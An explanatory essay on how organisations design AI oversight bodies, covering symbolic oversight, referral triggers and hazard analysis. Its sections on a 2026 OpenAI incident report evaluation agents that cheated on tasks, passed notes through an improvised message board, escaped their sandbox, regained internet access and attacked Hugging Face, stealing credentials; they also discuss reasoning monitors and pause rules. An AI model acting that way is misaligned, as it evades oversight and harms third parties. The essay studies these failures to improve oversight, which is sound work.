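# How organisations design AI oversight bodies that constrain decisions

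## What oversight bodies are and when they are only symbolic

An AI oversight body is a committee, board, trust or review office whose job is to check an organisation's decisions about artificial intelligence. An AI developer, for example, decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A hospital decides which diagnostic software its doctors may rely on, and a police force decides whether to use face recognition, and on whom. Some people will want to go ahead, often for good reasons, and the oversight body exists so that others also examine the plan.

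Some of these bodies exercise authoritative oversight, which means they change what the organisation builds, buys or releases. This includes cases where managers drop a plan because they expect an objection. Others provide only symbolic oversight: they signal to outsiders or staff that the organisation acts responsibly, without changing its decisions. Both kinds have members, charters and minutes, so an organisation chart is little help in telling them apart.

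### Five kinds of body

A board committee is a small group of directors who take on part of the full board's work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, as the OpenAI Foundation explained when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. OpenAI says company leaders brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. On paper, the committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

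Management review committees are lower in the organisation and closer to the work. Their members are executives or senior staff, who know the systems well but usually answer to the same chief executive as the teams they review. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose role comes from the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it needs and to decisions about its release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the group determines whether a model has crossed one of the framework's capability thresholds and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

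An external advisory board brings in people from outside the organisation, such as academics or civil rights lawyers, and can usually only advise. Axon, which makes Tasers for police forces, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

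Internal audit is a permanent office, such as Microsoft's, whose employees examine how the rest of the organisation works and report to the board. Auditors check whether the people responsible for an AI system followed the required steps, such as running the tests that company policy requires before a launch. They do not usually approve or refuse the system itself.

A trust that elects directors is further removed from decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the trust also advises the board and company leaders, and its appointees became a majority of the board when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined. The trust still influences a model release mainly indirectly,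 by choosing some of the directors who oversee the managers making the decision.

Organisations often have several of these bodies and need a way to divide the work between them. The best-known way is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks as part of their ordinary job. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who help, monitor and challenge those teams. The third line is internal auditors, who give the board an independent view of how well everyone else manages risk. In this model, the Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, a board committee sits above all three lines, and advisory boards and trusts stand outside them. The model is common in banking, although there is little direct evidence that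 it reduces risk.

### Why organisations keep structures that do not steer their work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic explanation of symbolic structure. Earlier researchers had repeatedly observed that an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and procedures, often has little to do with its daily work. Since formal structure coordinates work so loosely, Meyer and Rowan explained its spread by the legitimacy it brings. Society comes to regard certain structures as the mark of a competent organisation, and law, professional training and public opinion reinforce the expectation. An organisation that adopts them finds it easier to attract money, staff and trust. One that lacks them looks negligent, whether or not the structures do any good. Meyer and Rowan's examples include No Smoking signs, which protect a company against charges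 of negligence regardless of enforcement, and econometric analyses, which reassure investors even if no one reads them. An AI ethics board would be a similar example.

An organisation that adopts a structure for the sake of legitimacy also takes on rules that are too general to fit all of its work. Enforcing them strictly would slow the work down and expose where they do not fit, but the organisation would lose its good standing if it dropped them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations get around this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily practice differ from it. In their account, managers delegate difficult judgements to professionals without looking closely at the results, state goals vaguely, collect little data on performance and treat inspection as a ceremony. Outsiders mostly go along with it. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept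 credentials at face value because that is easier and more stable than inspecting.

None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan called the good faith that holds such organisations together "in no way fraudulent", and noted that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes in ways the formal rules do not allow for. They took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are less effective overall. Their paper proposes a theory for others to test, and many of its illustrations come from schools and hospitals. Still, they expected legitimacy to matter most where outputs are hard to appraise, and an AI oversight body is close to the extreme case because its main output is the harm it prevents.

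*Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Even among firms under identical pressures, practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses developed locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes not. So the sincerity of the people who set up an oversight body is a poor guide to whether it constrains decisions.

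Research on technology companies applies the same theory. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) treats AI ethics commitments and official structures as signals to outsiders that a company has adapted, while nobody inside is formally accountable for turning principles into outcomes. But it also allows that the staff who apply a policy can narrow the gap between principles and outcomes, because they decide what the policy means in practice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics workers who try to do this rather than serve as "ceremonial props". Their efforts can give a symbolic structure some real effect, though an arrangement that depends on particular people may not last after they leave.

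### Policies that nobody carries out and policies that miss their aim

Meyer and Rowan's decoupling is a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that focusing on this gap obscures a more prevalent and consequential one, between means and ends. In this second gap, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy is only loosely connected to the result it is supposed to produce. They linked this second gap to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring practice into line with policy. When organisations then monitor and evaluate activities whose effect is unclear, their internal structures grow more complicated, reform never finishes, and resources are diverted from their core goals.

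OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is probably an example of a policy that was not carried out. It commits the company to review the document at least once a year, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. A review need not lead to an update, so this does not prove that OpenAI skipped the review. But the document still did not reflect the company's restructuring of October 2025, including the Safety and Security Committee's place within the nonprofit and its power to stop a deployment, and a careful reviewer is unlikely to have missed that. Fortune (2026) reported a more serious allegation of the same type, which remains unproven. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without keeping to its own safety commitments.

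OpenAI's security incident of summer 2026 is the clearest recent case of a policy that people carried out without achieving its aim. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. On 27 June the company's incident responders traced suspicious agent activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents regained access to the internet, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code.

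One wrong judgement is weak evidence of a standing disconnect between means and ends, since the responders may have followed a sound procedure and still made a mistake. The incident also contained the older kind of gap, between what an organisation says and what it does. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems in internal use, yet the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. Real failures tend to mix the two problems, but the remedies differ. Stricter enforcement helps when staff ignore a policy, but it does not help a review detect a danger it is unable to see, and may only produce more paperwork.

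The common charge of "ethics washing" captures only part of the problem with symbolic oversight. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) distinguishes ethics washing from genuine action by whether companies turn their principles into regular practices. But a company could do that for every principle, with a form and a meeting for each, without changing which products it releases or when.

### Would the decision have been different?

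An oversight body therefore has authority to the extent that the organisation would have made different decisions without it. If the decisions that matter would all have been the same, the oversight is symbolic, however hard the members work. Authority also varies with the type of decision. A committee might have real influence over public releases and none over internal testing, where the events of summer 2026 took place.

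It is hard to tell from outside whether an oversight body constrains decisions, because outsiders see only what happened. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced security concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) does not name an oversight body that made the decision. The Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on the delay, or the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it. Executives may equally have acted on their own, since the delay came a day before AI company leaders, under pressure over the misuse of their models, were due to meet President Trump. The delay is therefore not evidence that any particular oversight structure works.

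Testimony from insiders is more useful. In November 2025 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) also quoted Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, who thought that OpenAI's new safety commitments could matter a great deal or could be "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which. Kolter later partly answered the question in testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held a model back on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

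If Kolter's account is accurate, the committee delayed some releases and is not purely symbolic. It is harder to say how much it changed, because Kolter was describing his own committee and the public does not know when the delays occurred, why, or what OpenAI did with the extra time. Unless OpenAI used a delay to change something, such as by adding a safeguard, the committee affected only the date of that release.

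Counting refusals does not show whether an oversight body constrains decisions. A body that never refuses anything may be a rubber stamp, or managers may have learned not to bring it bad plans. One that refuses often may be stopping projects that would have failed anyway. A body can also make a decision worse by blocking something useful.

### Four links between a bad decision and a different one

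It helps to break the question into steps. Suppose that an organisation is about to make a bad decision. For an oversight body to change it through review, someone must first refer the decision to the body. The members must then see the fault, and having seen it they must object. Finally the objection must hold against the people who want to go ahead, including anyone senior enough to override it. Written as probabilities:

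P(bad decision is changed) = P(it is referred) × P(the fault is seen, if referred) × P(the body objects, if seen) × P(the objection holds, if made)

Each term after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying the terms does not assume that the four steps are independent. No term can be larger than one, so the product can never exceed its smallest term. A veto that nobody can override maximises the last term, but it has no effect if decisions do not reach the body.

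Each piece of evidence bears on a different part of the accounting. OpenAI's commitments to Delaware on halting releases bear mainly on the last term. The first term concerns whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier sandbox failures, and Not For Private Gain found no public answer to that question. Axon's ethics board failed at the first term because the company did not bring it the school drone plan before announcing it. The advice OpenAI's incident responders gave on 27 June bears on the middle terms, because they knew about the case and either did not see how serious it was or did not press the point.

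The formula classifies every failure, but it cannot predict how often a body will fail. Its terms also affect each other. Managers who have lost an argument before a strict committee may refer fewer decisions to it next time, so that a gain in the last term lowers the first. The formula omits good decisions that the body delays or blocks. It also omits deterrence, because a team that abandons a dangerous plan when it expects a refusal never makes a referral.

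## How an organisation's view of the problem shapes its controls

An organisation's problem model is its working account of what can go wrong with its AI, where, through whom and why. Someone has to form this account before anyone can decide which plans an oversight body should see. Few organisations write all of it down, but it shows in the questions on a review form, the professions of the people who read the answers and the tests they ask for. When the problem model leaves out a danger, staff have no reason to refer it and members have no reason to look for it. The omission therefore lowers both the chance of a referral and the chance that the members see the fault, which are two terms of the formula.

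### Why a controller needs a model of what it controls

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that accidents can happen even when every part of a system does what its designers specified. Investigators had traditionally missed these accidents, she argued, because they looked for a chain of failures in which one part breaks and brings down the next. Her alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a pilot, a piece of software or a committee, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits and receives feedback about it.

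A controller chooses its actions using a process model, which covers the current state of the process, how that state changes and what each available action would do. If the model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even when nothing is broken. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. Investigators thought the jolt of the unfolding legs had most likely set off the touchdown sensors, and that the software, following its specification, had then registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

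Leveson applied the same analysis to managers and regulators, each of whom controls the level below through rules and learns about it through reports. An oversight body fits the scheme as a controller of the organisation's decisions about AI. STAMP distinguishes four ways in which a controller can act unsafely, and each has an equivalent in a review committee:

- It does not act when it should, as when nobody reviews a risky test.
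- It takes an action that creates a hazard, such as approving a system for a use that the evidence does not cover.
- It acts at the wrong time, such as after the launch.
- It stops too soon or carries on too long, such as by lifting a restriction before anyone understands what made it necessary.

STAMP is a method for analysing accidents, not for predicting how often they will happen. It is easy to overapply in hindsight, because an investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find a belief that turned out to be wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the people involved had information at the time that should have changed that belief.

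### What the good regulator theorem proves

People who want a mathematical basis for this idea often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. The paper's theorem proves much less than the claim its title suggests, that nobody can control a thing well without understanding it.

Suppose that a system is in a state S, which varies at random. A regulator observes S and makes a response R. The state and the response together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

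H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. They proved that the simplest regulator reaching this minimum always makes the same response to the same state. In symbols, R = h(S) for some function h.

To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes makes a response leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome, z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common overall as z₂. If the regulator always chose the first response in that state, some probability would move from z₂ to z₁. The distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore uses only responses that lead to the same outcome in a given state, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

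This function h is what Conant and Ashby meant by a "model". It need not describe how the system works, and it can map many states to one response. If the same response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model of the system. The theorem assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, whereas an oversight body has to infer it from documents and briefings. Predictable outcomes also need not be good, since a regulator that brings about the same disaster every time has an outcome entropy of zero.

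The theorem supports only the conclusion that a controller must be able to tell two situations apart when they call for different responses. If a committee's form has no question that separates a harmless test from a dangerous one, the committee will treat both alike, however clever its members are. The theorem does not prove that a board needs a sophisticated theory of AI. The stronger claim, that a controller with poor information needs a good working model to fill the gaps, rests on Leveson's accident cases and ordinary engineering experience.

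### How firms settle on a problem

Organisations seldom choose a problem model by comparing the alternatives and picking the best. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how the choice happens, based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project was for a company that referred car buyers with poor credit to dealers and wanted to improve the quality of these leads. A model cannot predict "quality" directly, so the team needed a measurable substitute. It moved between several, partly because of which data it could get, and came to treat a credit score above a cut-off as a sign of a good lead.

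Each substitute would have affected different people. A model that predicts what dealers will do may copy the dealers' prejudices, while one that predicts credit scores carries over any unfairness in the scores. Yet Passi and Barocas found that the team rarely discussed such consequences when deciding how to formulate the problem. Business staff, project managers and data scientists instead negotiated over what was feasible, useful and affordable. The fieldwork covers one team, so it cannot show how common this is, but it does show how a question of fairness can be largely settled before an ethics reviewer would normally get involved. A reviewer who then checks the finished model for bias will not examine how the team formulated the problem.

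Oversight bodies form their view of the problem in much the same way. The department that proposes the body usually writes the first form the body uses, and tends to ask about the dangers the department already handles. Suppose a company buys software to score job applicants' CVs. The table shows four views of this software and the controls each would produce.

| View of the tool | Trigger for review | Reviewers | Evidence demanded | Usual remedy | Blind spot |
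|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Use in a place that regulates automated hiring; a complaint | Employment lawyers, compliance staff | Selection rates by sex and ethnicity; copies of notices to applicants | Notices, contract terms, a formal audit | Harms that are lawful or hard to prove |
| Statistical error | A new model version; a fall in accuracy | Data scientists | Error rates for each group on test data | Retraining; a different cut-off score | Whether the test labels, often past recruiters' choices, were right |
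| Harm to applicants | A plan to reject people before anyone reads their CV | Recruiters, disability specialists, former applicants | Interviews with rejected applicants; results of appeals | A human reader, an appeal route, narrower use | Small differences that no single applicant could notice |
| Dependence on a vendor | Purchase, renewal or a vendor's update | Procurement and security staff | The vendor's test results; its terms for audits and updates | Audit rights, notice of changes, an exit plan | The employer's own use of the scores |

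The views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same figures. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 in each group are qualified. The tool passes 300 men, 280 of them qualified, and 250 women, 200 of them qualified. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. Here the rates are 25% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of about 0.83, so a lawyer who relies on the rule would see no warning. A data scientist would see that the tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women.

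Someone concerned with harm would ask what happens to the 320 qualified people the tool turned away, and whether any of them can appeal. A procurement officer might point out that the vendor will update the software next month, so all of these figures are provisional. A company could adopt all four views, but its reviews would be slower and there would be some conflict. Its lawyers, for instance, may not want the data scientists to keep records that a court could later demand.

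### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's security incident of summer 2026 shows how an organisation's view of a problem can affect the decisions of capable people with good tools. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models in its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to trace people's decisions over the preceding eight weeks.

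In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Training continued, and according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which is based on an OpenAI conference talk, the company began training a new, "highly persistent" research model on 11 June. The model could still use the message board, and a research model trained in that period later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

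On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents overloaded an internal server late on 4 July. The next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which also happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know that the board existed or understand what communication between the agents meant. But the May team and the June responders had both seen the board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within a day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging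 Face's production systems.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to start shutting down the evaluation. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found and learned that it had already replaced two of them. They then realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

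The decision to resume on 7 July is the most instructive. The staff quickly closed a security hole in a server, reported it to the software's maker and went back to work. That response was sensible if the hole was the whole problem, but the agents had been searching for any way out. Closing one did not stop the search, which made resuming dangerous. A similar mistake may explain the advice of 27 June, since hacking activity during a hacking test can look like the test working as planned. This explanation is an inference from what the staff did, because OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

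### Did a focus on release cause the failure?

OpenAI may have missed a danger that arose during training and testing because it had built its controls around the release of products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this reading. It identifies three kinds of cause. First, the models cheated on tasks, would not give up on seemingly impossible ones, communicated without permission and took up one another's goals. Second, the company had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all internal evaluations. Third, there were weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on.

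A rule tied to release could do little here. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-launch review would not have covered it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran in the test with reduced safeguards, unlike the GPT-5.6 models it sells. A pre-launch review would presumably have judged the version with its safeguards on.

The company's written rules followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It requires such safeguards during development only if the model reaches the higher "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model could therefore be quite dangerous without triggering the requirement for safeguards during development.

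But OpenAI did have controls on testing. It had built and tested a closed environment for the evaluations, and its security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it was also already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its large training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. A focus on release helps to explain why those monitors did not run on the hacking evaluations and why the models lacked safeguards that were standard elsewhere, but it cannot explain why people who received warnings let the work continue.

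In the second failure, staff seem to have treated the agents as test subjects inside a sound container, so they saw each warning as a fault in the container. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change of mind at the company level. The company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and later as the result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A security problem calls for better containment and faster patches, while misalignment also requires the company to change how it trains its models and monitor what they are trying to do.

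Critics think OpenAI had less excuse than this suggests. Not For Private Gain judged the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and quoted an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes some of this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post of the same day goes further, saying that they "should have".

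The critics are right that another escape was foreseeable, because after late May OpenAI had direct evidence that its agents would get around the limits on their internet access. When OpenAI later reconstructed the events, it dated the agents' first unauthorised changes on Hugging Face's site to 26 May, although it found no evidence linking those changes to the July attack. The responders only needed to find out why the agents kept getting out, and to delay the restart until they knew. They could have done that without predicting a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents over several days, which few people would have foreseen.

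### The gap in rules on internal use

The incident also exposed a wider gap. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's two sets of rules treat this internal use differently. The Preparedness Framework covers models that the company deploys internally, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, largely covers external deployment. Violating the newer framework can bring legal penalties in California, so the rules with more legal force apply less to internal models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly answers this criticism by stating that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices and that the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework where that document goes beyond legal requirements.

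Even a rule on internal deployment can miss a case like this one. Deployment normally means using a model for work, such as letting staff write code with it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and the first warnings came from training runs. To cover the whole life of a model, a company needs rules for at least three settings: training and testing, use by its own staff, and use by outsiders.

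OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and in all evaluations where the model can use tools. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and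 external deployment. By then, the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The new rules for responders may matter more than the extra monitoring. On 27 June, the default was to continue the run unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects people who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so uncertainty leads to a pause. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The responders' view of the problem still matters because they decide whether an alert is false. Someone who believes that strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test could dismiss the alert well within 30 minutes.

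OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the new system because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour. A future incident may look different. Responders also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and it did not prevent the breach.

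### How to revise a problem model

An organisation can learn from an incident, search for hazards before one happens, or bring in people who see the problem differently.

Incident reviews have the advantage of real evidence, and they work best when investigators ask why each decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it. In Leveson's review method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), investigators do this for every controller in turn. A CAST analyst reviewing the advice of 27 June would ask what the on-call staff thought normal agent behaviour looked like, whether they had heard about the sightings in May and what they would have lost by stopping the run. Investigators who record only the date of the advice cannot correct the beliefs behind it.

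The public does not yet have independent answers to those questions. The main outside study is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for six days. They had access to more than a thousand transcripts and concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' reasoning in detail but not that of OpenAI's staff, which only OpenAI is reviewing. Before the study came out, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

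Reviews also happen only after something has gone wrong. Hazard analysis is meant to find the gap beforehand. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed from STAMP, has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who directs what and who gets feedback from whom. Third, they ask when each control action would be unsafe, using the four types described earlier. Finally, they work out why a controller might take the unsafe action, including which mistaken belief would make it look right.

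An STPA of OpenAI's evaluations might have included the action "restart testing after a security incident", which is unsafe if the agents can still reach the internet. A controller might take this action because responders believe they have closed the only way out, or because those who know otherwise have not told them. From this the analysts could derive the rule that nobody restarts the test until someone has explained why the agents left their environment and shown that they can no longer do so. The analysts could write this rule without predicting which weakness the agents would find next.

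Simon Mylius applied the method to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case for a developer's internal AI agent that might try to smuggle out sensitive data, derived a list of unsafe control actions from it, and traced some of them back to their causes. The analysis found causal factors that a less structured one could miss. This evidence is useful but limited, because the case was hypothetical and the study could not measure whether the analysis would prevent accidents. STPA also depends on its first two steps, so if the analysts leave training runs out of their diagram, the rest of the analysis will omit them too.

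The fast pace of machine learning work is another obstacle. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked 30 industry practitioners for their reactions to STPA and an older method of hazard analysis. The researchers concluded that both methods could give useful structure to reviews of social and ethical risk, but would be hard to fit into that pace. A firm could start by applying such methods to the few decisions that are hardest to undo, such as giving a new model access to tools or restarting a test that staff had stopped.

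People from outside the dominant profession can question what its members take for granted. In the CV example, a recruiter may know that managers never look below the tenth name on the list, which makes the tool's official cut-off irrelevant. At OpenAI, other teams had some of the missing knowledge. The company concluded that new kinds of agent behaviour may not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. It also concluded that recognising them can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It plans to specify which teams must join the response to a misalignment incident.

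Adding specialists will not help if the form and the agenda stay the same, because the newcomers will answer the same questions as before. They need the authority to change what counts as an incident. A security engineer who finds agents passing notes through a server will naturally ask how they got write access and how to remove it. An alignment researcher on call on 27 June might also have asked why agents working on separate tasks were trying to reach one another, and what they would do once the server was fixed.

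## Which decisions reach the body, and when

An alignment specialist on an oversight body can't help with a plan the body never receives. Referral, the first step in the formula, requires an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, a trigger, a person who must make the referral, a point in the project by which they must make it, and a rule for approved systems that later change.

### From inventory to referral

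In the example of the company that buys software to score CVs, nobody can refer the software until someone knows the company has it. An inventory lists the AI systems an organisation builds or uses, usually with an owner, a purpose and the decisions that each one influences. Inventories tend to miss systems that arrived without a new contract. This company's inventory will probably include the scoring software, but it may well omit a ranking feature added in an update to the old recruitment system, or the free chatbot that one recruiter uses to compare candidates. Checking the inventory against software licences, invoices and network records would turn up some of these omissions.

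The trigger sets when an item on the list must go to the body for review. "Any tool that scores, ranks or rejects applicants" works fairly well because two people would usually agree on whether it covers a given piece of software. "Any high-risk tool" is a poor trigger because a project manager would have to assess the tool's risk, which is the purpose of the review, to know whether it needs one.

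One named person should have the duty to refer decisions to the body, since people who share a duty easily assume that a colleague has dealt with it. For recruitment software, that person might be the head of recruitment. But the head of recruitment also wants the software, so it helps if someone with less at stake can delay the purchase, such as a purchasing officer who will not pay the vendor without a review number. The deadline would be the signing of the contract, and a new version or use of the software would reopen the approval.

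Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose the inventory contains 90% of a company's risky systems, the trigger covers 80% of those, and owners refer 90% of the systems it covers. Only about 65% of the risky systems then reach the oversight body.

### Four kinds of trigger

Four kinds of trigger can send a decision to the oversight body. A use trigger depends on what a system is for, such as hiring or diagnosis. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of its intended use. A spending trigger applies above a certain contract value or training budget. The fourth is a request for review from any member of staff. People can get around any of these triggers, sometimes without meaning to.

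| Trigger | What it catches best | How people avoid it | What makes avoidance harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ordinary software in a sensitive setting | Describing the purpose narrowly, for example as "decision support" | Asking what happens to a person after the system gives its output |
| Measured capability | Powerful general models with no fixed purpose | Testing late, or testing a version with fewer tools | A test schedule fixed in advance; outside testers |
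| Spending | Large purchases and training runs | Splitting a contract; using free tools or bundled features | Adding up purchases from each vendor over a year |
| A staff member's request | Dangers that nobody put on a list | Discouraging requests, or never telling staff that they can make one | A confidential route straight to the body |

Price is a poor guide to harm, since a free CV-screening tool can reject as many qualified people as an expensive one. Spending triggers are still useful because finance departments are used to refusing payment when paperwork is missing, which makes the triggers hard to ignore.

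Capability triggers work only once a model has been built and can be tested, and OpenAI's hacking evaluations in the summer of 2026 showed that testing can itself be dangerous. A developer therefore needs one trigger for review before a risky test starts and another for a worrying result. A staff request could also have triggered review in OpenAI's case, because the team that saw agents leaving each other notes in late May had noticed something that no list of uses or spending limit would have flagged.

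Combining triggers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a use trigger misses 30% of dangerous projects and staff requests miss 80%, using both would miss 24%, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, because a manager who disguises a project's purpose may also have staff who are afraid to report it. Staff requests would then catch few of the projects that the use trigger misses.

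### How Microsoft and Duke Health find the decisions

Microsoft decides which projects need review mainly by how they could be used. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) sets out three criteria for the company's Sensitive Uses programme. A project needs review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Because the criteria cover misuse, a team cannot avoid review by describing only the uses it intends. Staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any use that meets the criteria, according to Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft also has a category of restricted uses, and it cannot deploy AI applications made by others that fall into this category.

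The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

A separate and much larger stream of work covers generative AI products and features. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 of these before release in the same twelve months, or about ten every working day. No committee could discuss that many properly, so employees answer a few factual questions and software uses the answers to assign the project a set of requirements. This takes some of the judgement away from the project team, which describes the product but does not decide how risky it is. A team can still give a wrong answer, so Microsoft has added quality checks. The most informative statistic about this system would be how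 often those checks find that a project was assigned the wrong requirements.

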